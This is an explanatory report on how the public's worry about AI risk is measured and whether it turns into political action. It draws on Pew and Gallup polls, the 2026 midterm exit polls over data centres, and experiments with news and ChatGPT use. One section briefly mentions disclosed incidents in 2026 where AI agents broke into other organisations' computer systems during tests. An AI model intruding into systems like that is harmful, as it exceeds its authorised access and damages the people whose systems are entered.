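# Public Attention to AI Risk: Information, Competing Concerns and Political Behaviour

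## From worry about AI to political action: the questions and the basic concepts

Survey researchers have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014, and in the United States the answers now lean towards concern. Researchers who study public attention to AI risk ask whether this concern changes how people vote or otherwise take part in politics, how news and argument affect it, and whether it grows or shrinks relative to worries about prices, immigration or crime. The term "AI risk" covers catastrophes, up to human extinction, as well as ordinary harms such as losing a job.

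Two poll questions show why it is unclear whether worry about AI leads to political action. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. It also reports that 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next twenty years. Gallup (2026) instead asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026 has no separate row for AI, and 1% or less of respondents named the nearest category, the advance of computers and technology.

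Both results can be true of the same person. Pew asks people to react to AI by name and gives them a short list of answers, so someone who has not thought about AI for a month can truthfully say that it worries her. Gallup doesn't name any issues, so AI appears in its results only if respondents bring it up.

### From information to action

Three links connect what people hear about AI with what they do. Information changes risk perception, risk perception becomes salience, and salience becomes action. Even when there is evidence that one link is strong, the next may be weak.

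Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a possible harm is. A parent may think a serious dog bite improbable but terrible, and a winter cold almost certain but trivial. Information may leave these perceptions unchanged, or move different people in different directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. These figures are evidence against the idea that three more years of AI news make everybody more worried. They do not test how information affects risk perception, because nobody recorded what the two groups had read or heard in those years, and the question did not mention a particular harm.

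Salience means how readily an issue comes to people's minds and how much it affects their political judgments. The price of petrol is salient to a commuter who sees it on a sign every morning. An issue can lose salience without any change in risk perception. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research to general readers, an economic crisis or a pandemic can temporarily draw voters' attention away from immigration, and a summer of wildfires can do the same with crime, even though nothing has happened to ease the older concern. Similarly, a person may think it quite likely that AI will destroy millions of jobs and still judge the government by her grocery bill, because she pays it every week.

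Action is the last step, and usually few people take it. An issue public is the minority of citizens who care enough about one issue to act or vote on it. For example, the anglers who attend every hearing about a river are an issue public, while their neighbours, who also like clean water, stay at home. Mobilisation means getting people to take political action, such as signing petitions, donating, contacting officials, protesting or voting. Someone who goes door to door with a petition against a new road is mobilising their neighbours.

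Voters may care about an issue without changing their vote, because one vote has to cover every issue. After the midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit poll that over half of voters had considered AI data centres, the large facilities that run AI systems, a major factor in their vote. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. One explanation is party loyalty. Another is that local candidates may have differed little on the issue, because many Republicans had by then distanced themselves from unrestricted construction.

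People can also act without passing through the earlier links. A resident may fight a data centre over noise or water and have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous. In an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI and its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Votes against data centres are therefore a poor measure of worry about AI itself.

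An effect can shrink quickly along the chain from worry to political action. As an invented example, suppose a news story persuades an extra 10 people in every 100 that AI is a serious risk. If one in five of those ten comes to give AI real weight in politics, and one in four of these then acts on it, the story has moved one person in every 200 to act (10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per 100). This calculation understates the effect if the story reaches people who were already close to acting, because the last two fractions will be much larger for them than for the general public.

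### Kinds of harm and ways of presenting them

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, an idea most people have met in films. Immediate harms are those that people attribute to AI already in use, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A poll about one kind doesn't measure concern about the other. Pew's question on employment measures fear of lost jobs, while its question on daily life lets respondents decide what to be concerned about. Some critics also hold the distraction hypothesis, which is that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms.

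Framing means presenting a subject through one of its aspects. A butcher can label the same mince "90% lean" or "10% fat". A campaigner can likewise present AI as a matter of jobs, children's safety or human survival, and people may respond differently to each.

An information treatment is a set of facts, news or arguments that researchers show to a randomly chosen group of people. The researchers then compare the group's answers with those of people who did not see the material. For example, a café chain could print calorie counts on the menus of half its branches, chosen at random, and compare what customers order there with what they order at the other branches.

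### How researchers establish cause

In the café example, it matters that the branches were chosen by lot. If managers could volunteer their branches, the calorie counts might end up in districts where people already ate lightly, and we couldn't use the comparison to measure the counts' effect. Under random assignment, chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so on average the two groups differ only in the treatment, and the difference between their answers estimates its effect.

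Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in a study read an article about AI and jobs. Afterwards, 60% of the readers and 52% of the others call AI a serious risk, so the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. Chance still leaves some imbalance between groups of this size, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. Such a study would probably not detect an effect of 2 or 3 points. It also measures answers given a few minutes after reading, by people who did not choose the article.

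A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. Pew's figure for people more concerned than excited about AI went from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. That is a rise of 15 percentage points, or about 41% of the starting figure. Both descriptions are correct, but the second sounds larger. The Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points for its 2026 sample, so the two-point increase since 2025 may be due to sampling error, but the increase since 2021 is far too large to be explained that way.

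Preregistration guards against mistaking chance results for real effects. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses, main outcomes and method of analysis before they see the data. Without such a record, a team could test an article's effect on twenty separate questions and report only the one that showed a change. At the usual significance threshold, an article with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a false positive on each question, and a 64% chance of producing at least one across twenty independent questions.

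Much of the evidence on voting comes from surveys without random assignment, where a correlation between worry and the vote is easy to misread. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo reported, 48% of those who opposed data centres meant to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Part of that gap would exist even if data centres had never changed a vote, because 76% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. If these groups were equal in size, Democrats would make up 39% of opponents and Republicans 27%, a Democratic lead of 12 points from party membership alone.

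To address this, the researchers adjusted statistically for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, and the association remained. But adjustment removes only the differences that a survey has measured. Dislike of President Trump, who strongly supported data centre construction, could lead a person both to oppose data centres and to vote Democratic, in ways that party affiliation doesn't capture. Causation may also run the other way, because many Democrats campaigned against data centres and a voter who already favoured one of them may have adopted the candidate's position. The article's headline says that the backlash helped Democrats win, but its text claims only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. An experiment that randomly assigned positions on AI to candidates would address both objections, but it would measure hypothetical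 votes.

### Who has a stake in the answers

Campaigners for AI safety measures have limited money, so they need to know which step from information to concern to political action is weakest. If information raises concern but that concern never affects political behaviour, more publicity will achieve little, and they might do better to organise the few people who already care.

For the AI industry, the question is whether unpopularity does it any harm. Before the midterms, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argued that defeats for prominent supporters of data centres could make other politicians more willing to restrict the centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026) reported that the results unsettled investors who see data-centre construction as central to the AI boom, though analysts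 cautioned that many other issues had shaped the vote.

By early September 2026 campaigns and outside groups had already spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Elected officials often know little about AI themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%). Yet 52% said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Such officials may well look to voters for guidance, and polls are of little help to them if they measure worry about AI but not how much it affects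 political behaviour.

### What researchers knew in January 2025

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, reviewed polls and academic studies, mainly from North America and Europe. It also analysed a new database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. It concluded that awareness of AI was rising and that the American and British publics were perhaps more concerned than optimistic, with many people holding mixed feelings. Job loss was among the most prominent perceived risks. People wanted AI to be managed carefully but had only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do so. Those who understood more about AI were often more optimistic about it but could be more worried about particular risks, so information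 may not shift attitudes in a single direction.

In the 189 studies that polled the public, 88% of the questions dealt with beliefs and knowledge, 4% with feelings and 7% with behaviour, so researchers had worked mostly at the beginning of the chain. Sampling was also often weak. Among the 112 studies with information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Only 11% of surveys offered "don't know" as an answer, so some respondents may have formed an opinion only when asked for one.

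Few studies followed opinion over time. Germany had a monthly survey of a thousand people from 2020 to 2024, and British government bodies had run several repeated surveys, but Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-term tracker in the United States. That judgement is slightly too harsh, since Pew had by then asked Americans about their concern and excitement in four successive years. One repeated question is still limited evidence, and it cannot show whether the people who grew more worried also changed their politics.

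How concerned someone is about AI does not show how they intend to vote, and in their review Dreksler and colleagues thought existing polls "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI risks. Their appendix lists thirteen open questions. Several concern what shapes opinion: how large-scale AI harms or disasters would affect people's views, whether the subject will divide the parties and what cues party leaders will give, how talk of an international AI race affects support for cooperation, what explains differences between cultures, and how perceptions of risk and benefit depend on each other. Two are mostly not political and concern AI companions and the effects of extreme automation on wellbeing, skills and people's sense of meaning. Another is how anxious people are about AI from day to day, and how that anxiety will interact with anxiety about the climate.

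The remaining questions in the appendix concern political behaviour. They include how automation will affect political attitudes, especially if it reaches the work of educated and well-paid people; what will drive protests and social movements about AI, and what they will achieve; how people's experience of AI as consumers relates to their views of it as citizens; and how a sense of fairness affects policy preferences. The twelfth question combines two problems that researchers had mostly not studied: how attitudes to AI will translate into acts such as voting, and how people weigh AI against other public issues.

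## How attention to AI is measured, and why the measures disagree

Pew's and Gallup's results on AI still differ when both survey American adults in the same month, as they did in July 2026. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,554 adults, carried out from 6 to 12 July, in which 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy and 44% about people being unable to find work. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July and asked them to name the country's most important problem. Fewer than 0.5%, or at most five people after weighting, gave an answer that Gallup filed under the advance of computers and technology.

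Differences in when the surveys were run and who answered them cannot explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from how the question was asked. Besides open questions and ratings, researchers use forced-choice questions and records of behaviour such as internet searches, which can give different results again.

### The open question

Gallup's interviewers ask the "most important problem" question by telephone without offering a list of answers, and Gallup then sorts the replies into categories. Some people name more than one problem, so the July percentages add up to 133, or about 1.3 answers per respondent. A person's third or fourth concern therefore rarely appears in the results.

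People answer the question with whatever is at the front of their minds, and that can change fast. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* describes a poll from 2 to 16 February 2026, just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Fewer than 0.5% of adults in that poll named war in the Middle East. The share rose to 5% in March and 8% in April. So an inability to pick up unfamiliar problems doesn't explain AI's low score.

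The best-known criticism is that the word "problem" makes the question mix up how much an issue matters to people with how badly things are going, as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). Someone who cares a lot about schools will not name them if she thinks they are fine.

For example, in Gallup's long series, 86% of Americans named an economic problem in February 2009, but only 10% did in January 2020. Americans very likely still cared about their incomes, but the economy had improved, and the share rating it as poor had fallen from 69% to 8%. Bad conditions do not guarantee a high score, however. In July 2020, during the pandemic, 33% called the economy poor but only 9% named an economic problem, presumably because other troubles came to mind first.

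Wlezien's criticism matters more than usual for AI because Gallup asks about the problem facing the country *today*. A person who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs in the 2030s, or who fears human extinction later in the century, may consider AI the most important issue and still answer "prices". The question therefore probably understates concern about existential risk, by an unknown amount.

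Sorting replies into categories can also hide some answers about AI. A woman who thinks AI will take her job may just say "jobs", and someone who lives beside a data centre may say "electricity" or "pollution". But few answers could be hidden this way. In September 2026, 1% of American adults gave answers sorted under computers and technology, 1% under unemployment and jobs, 1% under the environment and less than 0.5% under energy. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total would be only about 3%. The technology category may also include complaints about smartphones or social media, in which case the figure for AI alone is lower than 1%. Still, 1% of adults is more than two million people, which would be a sizeable issue public.

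Pollsters ask versions of this question in other countries. Gallup asked one to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Americans ranked politics first, as people did in only eight other countries. In Britain, the Ipsos Issues Index asks for the most important "issue" rather than "problem", again without a list, and then for any other important issues, so people can also name lesser worries. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, people choose up to two issues from a list. Because the formats differ, a score for AI in one of these series cannot be compared directly with Gallup's American figure.

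### Closed ratings

In a closed question, the pollster names the issue and the respondent rates it. Gallup (2024) drew on a list of 22 issues, read in random order, and asked how important the candidates' positions on each would be to the respondent's vote for president. The options were extremely, very, somewhat or not important. Among registered voters, 52% called the economy extremely important, and 90% called it at least very important.

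Ratings show how many people take an issue into account at all, including those who would not have thought of it without help. They do not separate a person's first concern from her sixth well, because she can give both the top rating. Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey that asked 5,103 adults how big various national problems were. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) lists five that more than 60% called "very big": money in politics (74%), the affordability of healthcare (73%), inflation (66%), the federal budget deficit (64%) and the parties' ability to work together (64%). The percentages for these five and for drug addiction, gun violence, illegal immigration and unemployment sum to 519, so the average adult considered more than five of the nine problems very big. When Gallup asked its open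 question that month, 2% named the deficit.

People also seem to use ratings to judge whoever is in power. Between May 2024, under President Biden, and April 2026, under President Trump, the share of Republicans who called inflation a very big problem fell from 80% to 55%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 74%. The overall share rose only slightly, from 62% to 66%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues before the midterms, which may partly reflect the same effect. If Democrats rate AI as more important than Republicans do, some of the difference could reflect dissatisfaction with the Trump administration.

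Gallup used both formats about a month apart in autumn 2026. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives the closed ratings, from 1,057 registered voters interviewed between 1 and 19 October. The open answers come from a September survey of all adults.

| Issue | Named as most important problem, Gallup, September | Called extremely important to their vote, UA.News, October |
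|---|---|---|
| Economy | 31% (all economic problems) | 50% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 50% |
| War with Iran | 7% (war in the Middle East) | 47% |
| Immigration | 10% | about 40% |
| Climate change | 1% (with environment and pollution) | 29% |

Healthcare ties with the economy in one column and is far behind immigration in the other. Climate change is the most useful comparison for AI. Its category drew 1% in the open question, the same as technology, yet 29% of voters called it extremely important in the closed question, where it came last of the eleven issues. A large gap between open and closed results is therefore normal for issues that few people name unprompted, including AI.

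### Forced choices

Some polls make people choose between issues instead of rating each one. In the exit poll for the 2026 midterms, voters picked their most important issue from a list, and CBS News (2026) reports that the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Choosing one issue is closer to voting than rating each issue is, because a voter also has to cover every issue with one choice. However, this format records only each person's top issue, so AI would score zero even if it were every voter's second concern.

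Results also depend on which issues are on the list. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey by a Washington news outlet, offered ten issues in April 2026 and combined each respondent's top three. AI and data centres got 6%, while "inflation and rising cost of living" got 93% and "the economy" got 74%. At least two-thirds of respondents must therefore have used two of their three choices on what is arguably one subject.

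The 6% figure for AI is weak evidence about voters because it comes from senior congressional staff guessing what the public would care about. They put voting rights and democracy even lower, at 5%, but in November voters ranked the state of democracy second, so the staff may have been just as wrong about AI.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in a pre-election survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as concerns. It also cites a separate poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, but that result doesn't show how much the issue mattered to them.

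### Searches and news coverage

Researchers can use search records to measure attention without polling anyone. Google Trends, the usual source, estimates what share of all searches in a place contain a given term and scales the results so that the highest share in the chosen period equals 100. Its daily figures can show whether interest jumped on the day of an announcement and how soon it faded, which a monthly poll might miss.

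It is hard to tell from search data why people searched. A search for "AI" may come from a worried parent or from a pupil who wants help with an essay. A narrower phrase such as "AI extinction" is less ambiguous, but people who search for it may be curious rather than worried. Few people use such phrases, so a small number of enthusiasts can produce a steep rise. The scale also does not show the number of searches, so a peak of 100 could represent millions or a few thousand.

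News volume, the number of articles or broadcasts that mention a subject, measures what editors and reporters are paying attention to. Coverage may influence the public, but most people can miss a subject even when it is heavily covered. A simple count of AI stories includes product launches and share prices as well as reports of harm, so researchers who want to measure coverage of risk have to classify the stories first.

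### How 1% and 56% can both be true

In early figures from the midterm exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them "a major factor", a total of 56%. CBS News puts the total at over half and adds that this was not the most crucial issue. The early figures may have changed slightly since. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explained that the survey firm SSRS combined interviews at polling places with thousands from before election day for the previous year's exit poll, and would later weight the findings to match the actual results. Similar weighting would not bring the 56% close to the 1% in Gallup's September poll.

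The same person's views could be consistent with both results. A voter might tell Gallup in September that the biggest problem is the cost of living. When an exit pollster asks her about several issues in November, she might call the cost of living and corruption crucial, and AI and data centres a major factor because she has read about a data centre planned nearby. Asked for her single most important issue, she might still pick the economy. She would count towards the 56% but not the 1%, even though her views had not changed.

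CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters in the exit poll called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said this of the cost of living. AI and data centres were more than 30 points behind both. According to CBS News, the gap was similar at the top of the scale, where majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, compared with 23% of all voters for AI and data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) therefore overstates the exit poll result when it describes data centres as "a top issue" for a majority of voters.

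These comparisons show how the figures rise when respondents can rate every issue highly. Corruption, the cost of living and AI together come to about 236%, so the average voter called more than two of the three at least a major factor. Prompting is the other large influence. The July surveys by Pew and Gallup suggest that naming AI and asking people to rate it can together raise the figure for AI from less than 0.5% to 49%, even among the same population in the same month. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of being free to rate everything highly. To separate them, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample to rate AI and the other half to choose one issue from a list that includes it.

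The exit-poll item also asked about AI and data centres together. Few opponents of data centres in the August survey gave distrust of AI as a reason, and someone who wants data centres built, such as an electrician hoping for work on the site, could also call the pair crucial. But CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. The 56% therefore includes some concern about AI itself, but the item doesn't measure how much, or whether the concern is about jobs, misinformation or catastrophe.

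The difference between voters and adults in general contributes very little to the disagreement. The two groups differ in age. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports, from a survey of more than 100,000 voters, that only about one in ten was under 30, whereas people aged 18 to 34 made up about a quarter of Gallup's weighted July sample. But even if 40% of adults voted and they included everyone who had named technology to Gallup, that 1% of adults would be only 2.5% of voters.

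### Did the security incidents of summer 2026 raise attention?

In July and August 2026, AI companies and outside investigators disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. If the news made AI more salient to the public, Gallup's monthly series should show a rise. The July interviews ended on the 19th, before most of the disclosures, so July can serve as the last month before the news, and August and September as the months after it. Gallup (2026) and Gallup's April results extend the series back to December 2025.

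| Month | Computers and technology | War in the Middle East | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1% | under 0.5% | 19% |
| January 2026 | under 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| February | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 20% |
| March | under 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| April | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| May | under 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| June | under 0.5% | 4% | 9% |
| July | under 0.5% | 3% | 12% |
| August | 1% | 5% | 10% |
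| September | 1% | 7% | 10% |

The technology figure rises after July, but it had also been 1% in December and April, long before the incidents. Rounding makes the change harder to judge, because a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would look the same in this table as a rise from 0.1% to 1.4%.

Sampling error is another problem. Gallup gives a margin of error of ±4 percentage points for its July sample, but that applies to answers near 50%, and the margin is smaller for rare answers. For an answer given by 1% of 1,200 people, it is roughly 0.8 points, if Gallup's weighting has the same effect as it does for the whole sample. If the unrounded figures were 0.3% in July and 1% in August, the rise would be 0.7 points with a margin of about 0.9, so the share of the public giving that answer might not have risen.

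Combining months reduces the error, but the result then depends on which months are included. The following estimates assume that every month's sample was about the same size, and that "under 0.5%" means 0.3% and "1%" means exactly 1%. Comparing May, June and July with August and September gives a rise of 0.7 points with a margin of error of about 0.6, which is just statistically significant. If the "before" period starts in December instead, the rise shrinks to about 0.5 points and is no longer significant. An analyst who looked at the table first could choose the period that gave the answer she wanted, which preregistration would prevent.

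A large effect is much easier to rule out. A jump from 0.3% to 2% would have exceeded the margin of error between two single months, and no rise close to that size occurred. The incidents did not raise attention to AI the way the attack on Iran raised attention to war in the Middle East. They may have had a small effect, or none. Even a clear small rise would not show that the incidents caused it, because candidates were campaigning over data centres in the same months.

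Gallup would need roughly 9,000 interviews a month, nearly eight times its July sample, to reliably detect a true rise from 0.5% to 1%. A closed question asking people to rate AI, repeated monthly with the same wording, could detect a modest change with far fewer interviews, but it would show only how people rate AI after an interviewer has mentioned it.

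## What information about AI does to beliefs and policy preferences

People who read about AI's harms or benefits often change their minds about AI within minutes. Their views on what the government should do about it usually change much less, and in some experiments researchers detected no change. The difference depends on the policy and on whether people read about AI or try it themselves.

### How an information treatment works

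In a typical experiment, survey software randomly gives some respondents a text, a video or a task. The control group may get nothing, or a placebo, such as a text of similar length about fashion. A placebo is better because reading anything takes effort and can affect mood, and researchers want the groups to differ only in the content they see. Researchers then ask respondents for their opinions. Some also check whether respondents took in the material, and a few contact them again days later.

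Experiments on information about AI use four kinds of treatment: facts, framed news, demonstrations and hands-on use. If the subject were electric cars, these could be telling someone how far one travels on a charge, giving her a magazine article about drivers who love theirs, driving her round the block, and lending her the car for a weekend. Facts and framing overlap, because selecting only the true facts that make AI look bad is also framing.

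### Facts and framed news

In May 2024, researchers in the United States ran an experiment with about 3,000 people. One group read a mock news article on the harms of AI, another read one on its benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The negative one warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. The experiment is therefore more informative about how people respond to warnings of immediate harms than to warnings of existential risk.

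Respondents rated AI's likely effect on five areas of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The negative article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points and the positive one raised it by 0.40. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. Support for federal regulation changed least, rising by 0.21 points after the negative article and not changing significantly after the positive one.

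The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, a design flaw that could distort these figures. The control group had no article, so it kept the kind of impatient people that the other two groups lost. If impatient people think differently about AI, part of each effect comes from this difference in who stayed in the study. But the same rule applied to the readers of both articles, and their ratings of AI's effects still differed by 1.2 points, so the articles did change beliefs.

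*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans, using shorter texts on a narrower subject. Some respondents read that AI can save energy and help monitor the environment, others read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. Respondents rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group averaged 8.5. The text on environmental harm lowered the average rating by 29.4 points, and the text on benefits raised it by 20.5.

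Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale of the same length, rose by 5.4 points after participants read the text on costs. The rise was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.027), which counts only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted in advance. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Support fell by 4.2 points after participants read the text on benefits, but this change was not significant even on the one-sided test.

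The two experiments used different scales, but we can compare their results by expressing each change as a percentage of the scale's full range.

| Treatment | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| News article on harms | 13.3%, more negative | 3.5%, more support |
| News article on benefits | 6.7%, more positive | no significant change |
| Text on environmental costs (Brodeur and colleagues) | 14.7%, more negative | 2.7%, more support |
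| Text on environmental benefits (Brodeur and colleagues) | 10.3%, more positive | 2.1%, less support (not significant) |

In each row, support for regulation moved at most about a quarter as far as beliefs did. This may be partly because support had little room to rise. In the environmental experiment, the control group's support was already about 71% of the way up the scale. But support had plenty of room to fall, and the encouraging texts did not lower it much either.

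Some policy preferences were easier to change. The text on environmental benefits, which described how AI can make buildings more energy-efficient, raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and air conditioning by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the text and the policy were about almost the same thing. Most people had probably also never thought about such subsidies, whereas many probably already had a general opinion on regulating companies.

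Attributing a text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. It affected only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and one significant result among so many is about what chance would produce. The text on environmental harms affected opinions beyond the environment, lowering people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points.

Information may have more effect on decisions that people can make by themselves. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers short videos summarising evidence on AI's productivity benefits or its potential to displace workers, or a placebo video. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so the average manager who saw it was less willing than roughly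 two-thirds of those who saw the placebo. A manager can act on that intention at work, but a citizen who comes to favour a new law can do little about it alone.

### Forecasts and warnings of extinction

People can't check a forecast until its date arrives, so its effect probably depends on whether they find it believable. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI and jobs. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date.

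*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that the three forecasts, taken together, increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned than those with later dates.

*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible. This does not show that the 2060 forecast worked better than the others. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them is up to 5.6 percentage points. One forecast's effect can therefore easily be statistically significant and another's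 not, even when their true effects are the same. The headline is also misleading, because the experiment tested whether forecasts *change* people's worry, and taken together they did increase it.

An older survey also suggests that the time frame has little effect on people's views. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they destroyed. Different versions of the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period, and the answers did not differ significantly. About a quarter said they did not know.

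There seems to be no published experiment in which a random subset of participants read an expert's warning of extinction and all participants then say what they want the government to do, although Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about existential risk to study the distraction hypothesis. A very short warning had little effect on general support for AI when Bingaman and colleagues (2021) told some respondents that, according to "some", AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those respondents, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message. The warning also mentioned disrupted lives, so even this small difference may not reflect fear of extinction.

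Longer arguments may have larger effects, but the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk and a two-sided conversation. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people.

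These people had chosen to attend, and their estimates were high before anyone spoke. The researchers also had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice at one event. The most interesting result is that 60% of people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. Experts had probably heard the arguments before, so if the event changed minds, it was mainly among people who were new to the arguments.

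### Watching AI work and using it

Demonstrations of AI usually give people facts as well, so it is hard to tell whether the demonstration or the facts had an effect. In *Labor as Capital*, an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, the treatment group watched a short video about AI models that can communicate with customers, do administrative work and draft presentations. The video also emphasised that companies can train such systems on workplace data, so workers might have reacted to the AI's abilities or to the idea that their own work helps to train it. To separate these reactions, researchers would need another group that learns how workplace data is used without seeing what AI can do.

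Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and had each of them improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex passage. They asked 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the other 537 to work without it. They paid twice the usual rate and offered a bonus to the best tenth of each group.

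Contrary to the preregistered predictions, using ChatGPT did not make people more likely to expect job loss or more negative about AI. People who used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Unlike in the reading experiments, support for limits changed about as much as beliefs did.

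The same people became more supportive of government help for workers, especially training, and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggest that people were thinking of society as a whole (a "sociotropic" explanation). Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may expect to benefit from it and still want the government to help others who lose their jobs. This is plausible, but the researchers had not preregistered it and did not test it directly. The move to the left may also have resulted from the order of the questions, because people rated their own politics after answering questions about social policy and may have wanted to sound consistent.

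Summaries can make policy results sound firmer than they are. The University of St. Gallen's summary, *Does AI change what people expect from government*, reports that participants who used AI were more likely to support government job guarantees, but this effect is only borderline significant in the original paper.

The average effect on job worries also combines a fall among women with a small rise among men. The share of women who thought they would probably lose their job because someone else had better technological skills was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. For men, the share was 8% without it and 10% with it. These percentages represent few people, so the pattern needs checking in a larger sample.

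A half-hour session with a chatbot is also very different from months of working with AI. In a survey of workers, those who used generative AI for more hours a week were more afraid that it would displace them, even within the same group of occupations. This is a correlation, and people whose work AI can do well may both use it more and have better reason to worry. More fearful workers also tended to use AI for core parts of their jobs, such as programming, while less fearful workers used it more for writing. People doing the British tasks, which were all text-based, may have seen a tool that helps with part of a job rather than one that could take over most of it. Chatbots were also much less capable in July 2023 than they are now.

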